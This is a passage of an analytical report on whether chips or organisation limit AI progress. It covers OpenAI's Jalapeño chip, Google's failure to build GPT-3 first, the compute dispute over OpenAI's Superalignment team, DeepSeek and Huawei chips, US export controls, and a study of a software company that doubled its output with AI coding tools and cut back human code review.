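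It isn't clear how much AI contributed to the short schedule. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reports, but OpenAI hasn't published a figure. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also mention a very good team, plenty of money and practical design choices. The team also started afresh and, unlike Eagle's designers, didn't have to support older software. OpenAI does report that AI assistance reduced the area of two of the main computing circuits by 8% and 10%. Engineers can use such savings to fit more onto a chip, but the savings don't necessarily get the chip to the factory sooner.

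The evidence for a gain in speed is better for the software. A new chip needs programs that carry out each basic operation of an AI model efficiently. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wrote many of these programs for Jalapeño, some of which are about 3,000 lines long. When OpenAI tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it had no program for one unusual operation, and Codex wrote one without help from the engineers who normally do this work. In some tests the chip's speed more than doubled in under two weeks, with no change to the hardware. OpenAI also had a simulator that predicted the chip's performance to within 5%, so programmers could test their code before using a real chip.

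Early success in the laboratory may have little effect on delivery, as a comparison with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shows. Nvidia's Rubin chip reached tape-out in October 2025, a month before OpenAI's Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues judged that OpenAI had taken less time to get its software working and had better results to show by August 2026. But Nvidia was already beginning to ship Rubin systems to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Nvidia had a supply chain ready to produce in volume, while OpenAI was still arranging one.

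Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release a new generation of AI chips every year. A company can do this even if each generation takes three years to develop, provided that three teams work in parallel and start a year apart. This schedule depends on having enough engineers and on planning their work so that the teams don't need the same people or laboratories at once. OpenAI is also overlapping its chip generations. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote in August that future generations were already under way before the first was in regular use.

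Overlapping projects limit how much a faster chip can help engineers design the next one. If a company starts a chip every year and each takes three years to reach customers, the engineers who begin the fifth generation can use the second at best. Each chip therefore helps with the design of the one three generations later. Better AI models can help sooner. Nvidia's chips ran the models that helped to design Jalapeño, and OpenAI can give its chip designers an improved model as soon as it has trained one, on machines it already has.

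## Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek: different amounts of hardware, different organisations

AI laboratories do similar work on similar chips, so comparing them should help to separate the effect of hardware from that of organisation. The two best-known comparisons suggest opposite conclusions. In 2020 Google had more compute than OpenAI, but OpenAI was the first to show, with GPT-3, how much language models gain from size. Although DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with little hierarchy, has built strong models on relatively few chips, its founder says its main problem is chip supply.

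### Why OpenAI built GPT-3 first

In 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. One of them, Noam Shazeer, was soon talking about models with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. But OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, before Google had anything like it.

Google had the machines to train GPT-3. By OpenAI's figures, the training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. In July 2020 Google described a machine made of 4,096 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, with a peak speed of 430 petaflop/s. If a long training run reaches a third of the peak speed, this machine could have trained GPT-3 in about 25 days.

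David Luan blames Google's failure to make GPT-3 on the way it shared out its chips. Luan led engineering at OpenAI while it was building GPT-3, then spent a year leading Google's work on language models. He describes the "Brain Credit Marketplace" at Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories, in the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. Researchers received credits and used them to buy time on chips, at prices that depended on supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. If 19 colleagues each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of one another, the chance that all of them would agree was only 14%.

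A market like this works well for small experiments, because each researcher can judge whether a run is worth the compute, but not for a giant model, which needs more compute than any one researcher can buy and mostly benefits people who didn't contribute any. At OpenAI, Luan saw his job as something like an investor's. He tried to gather people around a few good ideas, moved resources to the ones that worked and closed down the others. He says Google had no way of doing this, and that it should have given Shazeer half its TPUs. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worried that Google would finish first.

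Luan is an unusually good witness because he worked on both sides, but he saw the credit system only after GPT-3, and he presents decisions he had helped to make in a good light. One of the interviewers also pointed out that any laboratory with too few chips needs some kind of market for them, even if people trade in political favours. Luan does think hardware mattered, and calls this period of AI "a story of compute", but he argues that a laboratory's chips help with a giant model only if it can put enough of them on one job.

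Google did run some very large jobs. In June 2020 its researchers, including Shazeer, described GShard, a translation system with 600 billion parameters. It used only a small part of its parameters for each word, so it took little compute to train for its size. Google trained it in four days on 2,048 TPU cores. Even if the cores had run at peak speed throughout, they would have done less than a seventh of the computation that went into GPT-3. Google could evidently bring many chips together for a few days, which fits Luan's account if it was much harder to get them for months.

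GShard also fits another explanation, that Google was making different research bets. Its researchers were trying designs that needed less computation and working on specific tasks such as translation, while DeepMind, its other main laboratory, worked on games and protein structure. OpenAI bet that a plain transformer would keep improving as it grew. It could not run as many projects as Google, so it had more reason to concentrate its spending on one. In 2019 nobody knew whether the bet would succeed. If Google's leaders didn't believe in it, they would not have given Shazeer half the TPUs under any system of sharing.

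Google was also cautious about products. It described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and another called LaMDA in 2021, but didn't release either to the public at the time, partly because chatbots can say false or offensive things. This caution helps to explain why OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first, in November 2022. It explains less well why OpenAI was first with GPT-3, because a company can train a model without risking its reputation by releasing it. Caution may still have had an indirect effect, since a company has less reason to use months of computing on a model it doesn't intend to sell.

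GPT-3 refutes the strongest form of the hardware view, that the laboratory with the most machines always makes an advance first. It can't show how long the credits delayed Google, or whether they mattered more than the research bets. To find out, Google would have had to change only how it allocated chips.

### Google after the merger

In April 2023 Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that a single focused team with Google's computing resources would make faster progress.

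Three years later the merger did not look like a success. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026, listed five companies able to spend billions of dollars on a leading model and called Google the most surprising failure among them. Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Yet in an informal survey of programmers, fewer than 1% preferred its Gemini models for coding, and several of Google DeepMind's own engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Anthropic's Claude. The essay suggests that Google's many established products had hindered it more than they had helped.

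Within months the rankings had changed again. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in October 2026, although only selected users had access to it. In November it ranked Gemini 4 Neon, which Google had just released, third, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The merger may have taken three years to improve Google's results, or Google's chips may eventually have made up for weaknesses in its organisation. The rankings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they change so often that a laboratory's place in any one month is weak evidence of how well it is run.

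According to Second Thoughts, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built two gigantic data centres in record time but kept losing important staff and could not make use of the first, Colossus 1. It was handing Colossus 1 over to Anthropic, which was so short of computing capacity that its services often failed. Anthropic's attempts to save capacity had accidentally made its programming tool worse at least three times. The chips were worth more to Anthropic than to xAI, so a shortage of hardware was holding back Anthropic but not xAI. However, much of Anthropic's shortage came from serving customers, not from developing its next model.

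### Disputes over chips inside OpenAI

People at OpenAI also argued about who should get the chips. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

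In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the team never got close to 20%, according to half a dozen people who knew its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish one paper, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew reports that a New Yorker investigation in 2026 put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

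Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023. That month Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. The sources said Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. If they are right, the team lost chips because of office politics, while OpenAI as a whole had at least as many as before. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

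How far OpenAI fell short is unclear, because nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept adding more. If its total had doubled, 5% of the old amount would have been 2.5% of the new one, which is not far above the New Yorker's figure. On the most generous reading, OpenAI may have delivered more than half of what it had promised for that period.

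OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. In the summer of 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether the company would honour the promise (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). The company said it had always meant the 20% for safety work in all its teams, and Altman repeated this in a post (reproduced in NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). This broad definition makes the promise much easier to keep, since a company can count many kinds of testing and training as safety work.

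Compute was clearly the binding limit for the Superalignment team. But refusing the team's requests for compute didn't necessarily slow OpenAI's development of AI, because the chips would have had to come from teams that were training new models or serving customers. The dispute was therefore mainly about OpenAI's priorities, and only partly about how fast it could work.

By late 2025 OpenAI was reviewing its research projects more often. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ranked about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, partly to decide which would get compute. Chen said the roughly 500 people in research were very creative in making "backroom deals" to get chips, and that the hardest decisions involved telling people their project would get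 nothing.

A ranking solves the problem Luan described at Google, because two people can move chips to a giant project without the consent of everyone who loses them. But those two people have to understand all the projects. If they spent a full 40-hour week on the ranking, they would have eight minutes for each project. Chen also said that OpenAI uses more compute to explore new ideas than to train the final models, so a bad ranking would waste more compute than a failed training run.

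OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attributes these conflicts to a shortage of hardware. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), he said that compute had been scarce at OpenAI for years, that every team had people whose productivity depended directly on it, and that the company's most intense conversations were about how to share it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which he said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. According to Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, he said that OpenAI had only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent for difficult work, and not enough compute for both at once. OpenAI had already taken compute away from Sora, its video generator.

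Brockman was defending OpenAI's enormous spending on data centres, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. His account is still believable, because OpenAI was giving up things it wanted to do. More chips might not end the arguments. Researchers with more compute tend to run larger experiments, as Gustafson found with users of parallel computers, so somebody will still have to decide whose experiments come first.

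### DeepSeek's chips and DeepSeek's organisation

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3 and published unusually precise figures for its training. It took 2.79 million chip hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip hour, the cost was $5.6 million. Five months earlier, Meta had reported using 30.8 million chip hours, on the slightly better H100, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 did better than that model on most measures.

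The $5.6 million covers only the training of V3, and DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek resembles OpenAI in using more compute for exploration than for final training, the total cost of compute was more than twice as high. DeepSeek may also have had many more chips than the 2,048 used for V3. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, cites a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that the company had access to over 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. If so, V3 ran on about 4% of them.

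Liang gave the interview in July 2024, when High-Flyer, his hedge fund, was paying for everything DeepSeek did. He said that the problem was the American bans on exporting advanced chips to China, and that money had "never been the problem". He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. Closing both gaps would therefore help as much as having four times as many chips.

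A young researcher at DeepSeek thought of a new version of attention, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. The new version needed only 5% to 13% of the memory of the usual one. According to Liang, the staff were mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and everyone who worked on that model had trained in China.

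Liang also said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the training chips at any time without approval, and that the company assigned more resources once an idea looked promising. This is surprising for a laboratory short of chips, but everyday experiments may have needed so few that the shortage affected only the largest training runs. The policy would probably fail at a company where thousands of people wanted the same chips.

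In the same interview, Liang said that China had enough capital for innovation but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. His emphasis on organisation is compatible with his complaint about chips. He thought most Chinese companies had not learned to organise original research. DeepSeek believed that it had, so its next limit was hardware.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence for good organisation than it seems. ByteDance and Alibaba had far more money and did not produce V3, which counts in DeepSeek's favour. But the interviewers noted that DeepSeek was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, so it had a hardware advantage over the other start-ups. Like Data General's Eagle, DeepSeek is famous because it did well, and similar laboratories may have failed unnoticed.

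By 2026 Liang was apparently also worried about training data. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates parts of a recording that circulated in China after DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in May. Liang has not confirmed that the recording is genuine. In it, he says that DeepSeek is behind American laboratories in high-quality labelled data, the examples people prepare to teach a model what good work looks like. He says the limit is time, because Chinese companies started only half a year earlier, and that neither money nor chips would speed up the work. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. Earlier in the meeting, however, he had said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to label as much as American companies, so money was evidently part of the problem.

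Liang also complained in the meeting that China had too many companies building the same kind of model, while the United States had about three. This is Luan's criticism of Google applied to a whole country. China might get more from its chips if fewer companies shared them, but a country with one or two laboratories would lose a lot if they made the wrong bets.

### The trouble with Huawei's chips

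Chinese companies can replace Nvidia's chips with Ascend chips from the Chinese firm Huawei, but switching delays them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips after the Chinese authorities encouraged it to. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and missed a planned launch in May. The newspaper's sources also blamed slow data labelling for the delay.

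Software was probably a large part of the difficulty. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, describes the software developers need for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and badly documented. It expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, and to accept higher costs when they couldn't get them. A company that has to change suppliers is therefore more limited by hardware than its chip count suggests, because its engineers must spend months making the new chips work. But if the authorities did push DeepSeek into trying Huawei's chips, a political decision caused part of the delay.

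DeepSeek has since made more use of Huawei's chips. According to TechNode, the company said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because a fault may spoil one answer rather than weeks of work. Some Chinese companies may be further ahead in training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

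### Export controls as a test of the hardware view

American export controls are closer to an experiment than any comparison between companies, because they reduce Chinese laboratories' supply of chips without directly changing how the laboratories are run. If hardware is the main limit on AI development, tighter controls should slow those laboratories down.

The early export controls were a poor test because China could still buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones. After the United States banned the export of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold China two modified versions, the A800 and H800. The H800's main disadvantage was that it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. When DeepSeek trained V3, it got around much of this by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the exchange. Gregory Allen told Congress that officials had understood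 the problem by December 2022, but the government didn't ban the modified chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the twelve months before that. V3 is therefore evidence only of what a good laboratory can do with slightly worse chips.

China's own factories can't yet fill the gap, mainly because they don't have enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI has estimated how much of this memory Nvidia and Huawei can use, and how much computing each gets from a gigabyte of it. Multiplying the two figures for each company gives a rough estimate of the difference in their total computing output.

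| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte of memory | Nearly 3 times | 9 times |
| Total computing (the product) | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Huawei's supply of memory should improve quickly, but Nvidia's chips are also improving, so the total gap only halves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, calculates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

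The gap between the largest data centres is smaller but still wide. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, these figures compare how many operations the chips can do per second, so they don't reflect the software problems that DeepSeek had.

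Second Thoughts estimated in the spring of 2026 that China was only about eight months behind, despite having so few chips of its own. This may mean that chips matter less than the hardware view implies, or that Chinese laboratories were getting compute and knowledge in other ways. They had stocks of older Nvidia chips, some bought smuggled ones, and they appeared to be learning from American models, for example by training on their answers.

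Chinese developers could also rent compute. The controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that nothing limited how much a Chinese customer could rent from data centres abroad, even on Nvidia's newest chips. Nobody outside the cloud companies knew how much Chinese customers were renting, so it is impossible to say how much compute went into a Chinese model or how efficiently its makers used it.

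The United States moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule that requires companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Moonshot's planners seem to think that compute sets their pace, since they would expect a much smaller delay if organisation or a shortage of ideas did. But the figure is a forecast, and it comes from a company that would benefit if the United States relaxed the rule.

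By early December the rule had been in force for about two weeks, too short a time to affect new models. Even if Chinese releases slow down in 2027, the cause may be hard to establish, because American companies and officials are also trying to stop Chinese laboratories from training on the answers of American models. A laboratory that loses its rented chips and its best source of training data in the same year won't be able to tell how much each loss slowed it down.

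## A software company that set out to double its output with AI

AI laboratories publish little about how their engineers work, but one company that buys their tools has given researchers access to its records. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers asking them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the program.

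*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, is a mid-sized firm with several hundred engineers that makes customer-support software for other businesses. It paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to have held the engineers back. Whether faster coding could double their output depended partly on how much of their work was coding.

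### How much of the week is coding

For *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues (2019) collected 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers about their working days. On a typical day, coding took 17% of the time, meetings 15%, fixing bugs 14%, email 10%, testing 8% and reviewing other people's code 5%, according to figures reprinted in *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Russo, Hanel and colleagues, 2021). Seventeen per cent of an eight-hour day is 82 minutes. Thomas Zimmermann, one of the researchers, said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2019) that developers wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one.

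In the later Microsoft survey by Kumar and colleagues, developers spent only 11% of their time coding. That figure is probably a median, so the mean may be somewhat higher. In their ideal week, they would spend 20% of their time coding and 15% designing systems. At the other extreme, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports 29% for coding and 14% for debugging, but it covers only 21 developers.

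Amdahl's law turns these shares into a ceiling on how much more developers could do if AI made part of their work instantaneous.

| Developers surveyed | Share spent coding | Ceiling if coding took no time | Share spent coding and debugging | Ceiling if neither took any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, published 2019 | 17% | 1.20 times | 31% | 1.45 times |
| Microsoft, published 2025 | 11% | 1.12 times | 20% | 1.25 times |
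| 21 developers, published 2026 | 29% | 1.41 times | 43% | 1.75 times |

These ceilings are all below a factor of two. Only the 21 developers could double their output, and only if AI also ran all their tests instantly. On these figures, the technology chief's target was close to impossible.

Cutting meetings would not necessarily have created more time for coding. Russo and colleagues surveyed 192 software engineers who were working from home in the spring of 2020. These engineers spent 8% to 10% of their time in meetings, compared with 15% for Microsoft's developers, but they did not spend significantly more time coding (18% to 20%). They spent more time than Microsoft's developers on testing, specifications, documentation and administration. The comparison is loose because the two groups worked for different companies. Meyer and colleagues also found that meetings were unproductive only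 while developers were in the middle of writing software, and were common and useful during planning and release.

### From 21 pull requests a month to 44

He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. That was 2.09 times as many, so the company had reached its target.

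He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started to use AI, because the first people to take it up had already been submitting far more pull requests than others. Other things also changed at the company in those months, so the researchers subtracted the change in output over the same period among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups' output would have changed in the same proportion without AI. Developers' output had not been rising unusually fast just before they started to use AI, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

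The email had little effect of its own. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started to use AI, and grew further as they accumulated AI-written code. By April 2026 the two effects together had multiplied output by an estimated 1.46, which is He and colleagues' main result. The gain depended much more on how heavily people used AI than on how long they had been using it. The quarter who used it most submitted about three times as many pull requests as before, average users submitted 5% to 26% more, and light users submitted no more. But a developer who gets a lot done also accumulates more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output.

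The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose for all developers at once, whether or not they used AI. This rise could have come from AI that affected everyone, such as automated reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 (if it caused none of this shared increase) and 2.09 (if it caused all of it).

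The true figure could also be lower than 1.5. The main method gives an average gain of 22% over all the months since each developer started. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically secure. These estimates are probably too low, because by 2026 there were few non-users left to compare with, and some of them had in fact used AI. Of the 113 developers who never appeared in the tools' usage logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. There is good evidence that AI raised output, but the size of the increase is poorly established.

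### Whether the developers were gaming the target

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. If developers had raised their count by splitting work into smaller pieces, their pull requests would have shrunk. Routine maintenance did not account for most of the increase either. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted an estimated 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds.

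Longer hours explain only a small part of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues calculate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make crude gaming unlikely, but they don't measure what the new code was worth. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. The researchers sorted pull requests into features and fixes partly by their titles, which AI tools write in a more regular form. Some of the extra fixes may have corrected bugs in AI-written code, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

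### Why output could pass the ceiling

Even the cautious estimate of 1.46 is slightly above the ceiling for the Microsoft developers of 2019, which they could have reached only if coding and debugging took no time. The heaviest users far exceeded that ceiling.

The main reason is that the ceiling is calculated as if every pull request added its own meetings and email, but much of that time is fixed per week. A weekly team meeting lasts an hour whether the team has merged ten changes or twenty. If AI halves the hours each change needs and a developer codes for as long as before, the developer makes twice as many changes and spends the same time in meetings. The ceiling does apply to a project that can't finish until people have made a certain number of decisions, so it limits how soon a product is ready but not how many changes developers make along the way.

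AI also lets people overlap tasks. Some participants in METR's experiments said they worked on something unrelated while an agent finished a job. The company's managers, who had written little code before, had the largest gain of any group, about 86%. They may have benefited most because they spend much of their day on other things, and the tool works without constant attention.

The timings reported by He and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same person in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones took 22% longer from the first saved code to the final decision, and the coding phase was only about 3% shorter. If developers complete twice as many changes and each takes a fifth longer, they have about 2.4 times as many in progress at once. The developers apparently produced more by working on more changes at once rather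 than by finishing each one sooner. AT&T's developers had similarly switched between two projects in the 1990s.

Some of the extra output was also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what engineers' AI spending measures, respondents often described using agents for exploration and tasks they would have put off. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% named experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value. Such work adds to a count of pull requests but may never bring a product closer to release.

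AI raised a developer's output by 44% in collections of code started since 2022. The increase in older collections was 12%, which could be chance. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, and anyone changing it has to know why earlier engineers wrote it as they did. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation.

All this used much more computing. Average spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. That is about $19 per pull request, not counting the company's other AI tool. An engineer's time costs far more, so the company had little reason to ration the AI.

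### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

The whole company submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because it had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Reviewers have to read their colleagues' code to catch mistakes and learn how it works, so faster coding had made their attention a limit on output.

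The company coped mainly by changing who did the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI approve some changes without human involvement.

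The number of pull requests that people reviewed rose roughly 2.4-fold (3.1 × 68/89). If the company had insisted that people keep reviewing 89% of all changes, and reviewers had got through no more than they actually did, total output could also have risen only 2.4-fold. Each developer would then have produced about 1.6 times as many pull requests, and the company would have missed its target. If it had insisted on written comments for 39% of changes, output per developer could have risen by only about an eighth. These figures are only illustrative, because under such a rule reviewers might have worked harder or managers might have given them more time for reviews.

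Pull requests that people still reviewed carefully remained slow. Before the increase, one in ten pull requests with a written human comment took longer than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Pull requests as a whole became faster again only because fewer of them received careful human review.

Reviewing less may have let more faults through. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, though the share that were merged also fell, from 91% to 85%. But these measures miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain in five years, so it is too early to say that the company lost nothing by reviewing less.

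*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* found a similar problem elsewhere. Of the 299 people who answered the question, 55% said they had to deal with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Dealing with it took an average of 1.6 hours a week, or 4% of a 40-hour week. The Microsoft developers of 2019 had spent only 5% of their time on all code review. Developers' reports of the hours AI has saved them leave out the time their colleagues spend on its output.

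### METR's trials

In METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks with AI, which seems to contradict these results. The 16 participants did 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI has helped them.

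Random assignment makes the trial better evidence of cause and effect than anything from the company, but the trial covered only a few developers, working on mature projects they knew well. AI could help them less because of that knowledge, and He and colleagues also found little gain in older code. The tools have also improved greatly since then. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant said the slowdown was believable for the earlier models but much harder to believe for those available when the results came out.

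The same participant had not submitted large, open-ended new projects, or tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. So the selection problem that spoiled METR's later experiment already existed in the first, and by the second it was serious. A programmer told METR about avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and nine that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but a trial that includes only the nine other tasks would show no effect.

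The later experiment covered more than 800 tasks, but its estimates were imprecise. The estimated time saving was 18% for programmers from the first trial, with a margin of error from 38% less time to 9% more, and 4% for new recruits, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and puts the overall speedup at about 6%, or 20% after allowing for the missing tasks and programmers with assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

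These results are closer to He and colleagues' than they look. A programmer who needs 18% less time for each task can do 22% more tasks in the same hours, which is the same as the main method's estimate of the company's average gain since adoption. The margins of error are too wide for the match to mean much. But METR timed single tasks, which can't capture the benefit of running several agents on different tasks at once, so AI looks less useful than it is. Timing single tasks also leaves out the time other people spend reviewing the result, which makes AI look more useful than it is.

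### DORA's surveys

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals every year about how quickly their teams deliver changes to users and how reliable those changes are. In its 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, greater use of AI went with slower delivery and less stable software. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that greater AI use now went with faster delivery, but still with less stable software. DORA suggests that teams have adapted to work faster, but their systems can't yet handle the extra changes safely.

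RedMonk (2025) explains that DORA compares people who share the same traits, environment and processes but use AI to different degrees. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because teams that take up AI eagerly may also be quicker to release unfinished work. The data are also self-reported, and METR found self-reports on this subject to be badly wrong. Even so, the change in direction between the two surveys is what one would expect if the tools were improving and teams were learning to use them.

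DORA's finding on stability is less reassuring than He and colleagues' figures on undone changes, but both can be right. A company may fix a fault with another change instead of undoing the first, and a release can fail because of how several changes interact, even if a reviewer would have approved each one.

### Was coding ever the bottleneck?

Coding had been limiting the number of changes the company made. With faster coding, it merged about twice as much per engineer, and at least part of the increase followed each developer's own use of AI. Programmers often say that coding was never the bottleneck in their work, but if that were literally true, the company would have ended up with more code waiting for approval and hardly any more merged.

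Coding and review seem to have limited the company's output about equally. The company could use the extra code only because it stopped asking people to review so much of it. A company that bought the same tools but kept its old review rules might therefore have concluded that AI didn't help much.

The limit on review was organisational, because it came from a rule about who had to approve a change and from the time people had to review it. The company relaxed this limit partly with more computing, by using AI reviewers. The car maker whose engineering changes waited for a manager's weekly meeting didn't have that option, nor did the AT&T engineer who lost more time to reviews than to any shortage of equipment. How far a company can safely rely on AI reviewers depends on how good they are, which researchers have only begun to test.

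The saying may still be right about finished products. Besides writing code, people have to decide what to build, agree on it with other teams and find out whether it works for users. None of the studies timed those steps. The researchers who studied the company had no access to its release records or its list of known faults, so they could not tell whether twice as many changes brought new products to customers any sooner.

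## Estimates of whether research labour can replace computing power in AI laboratories

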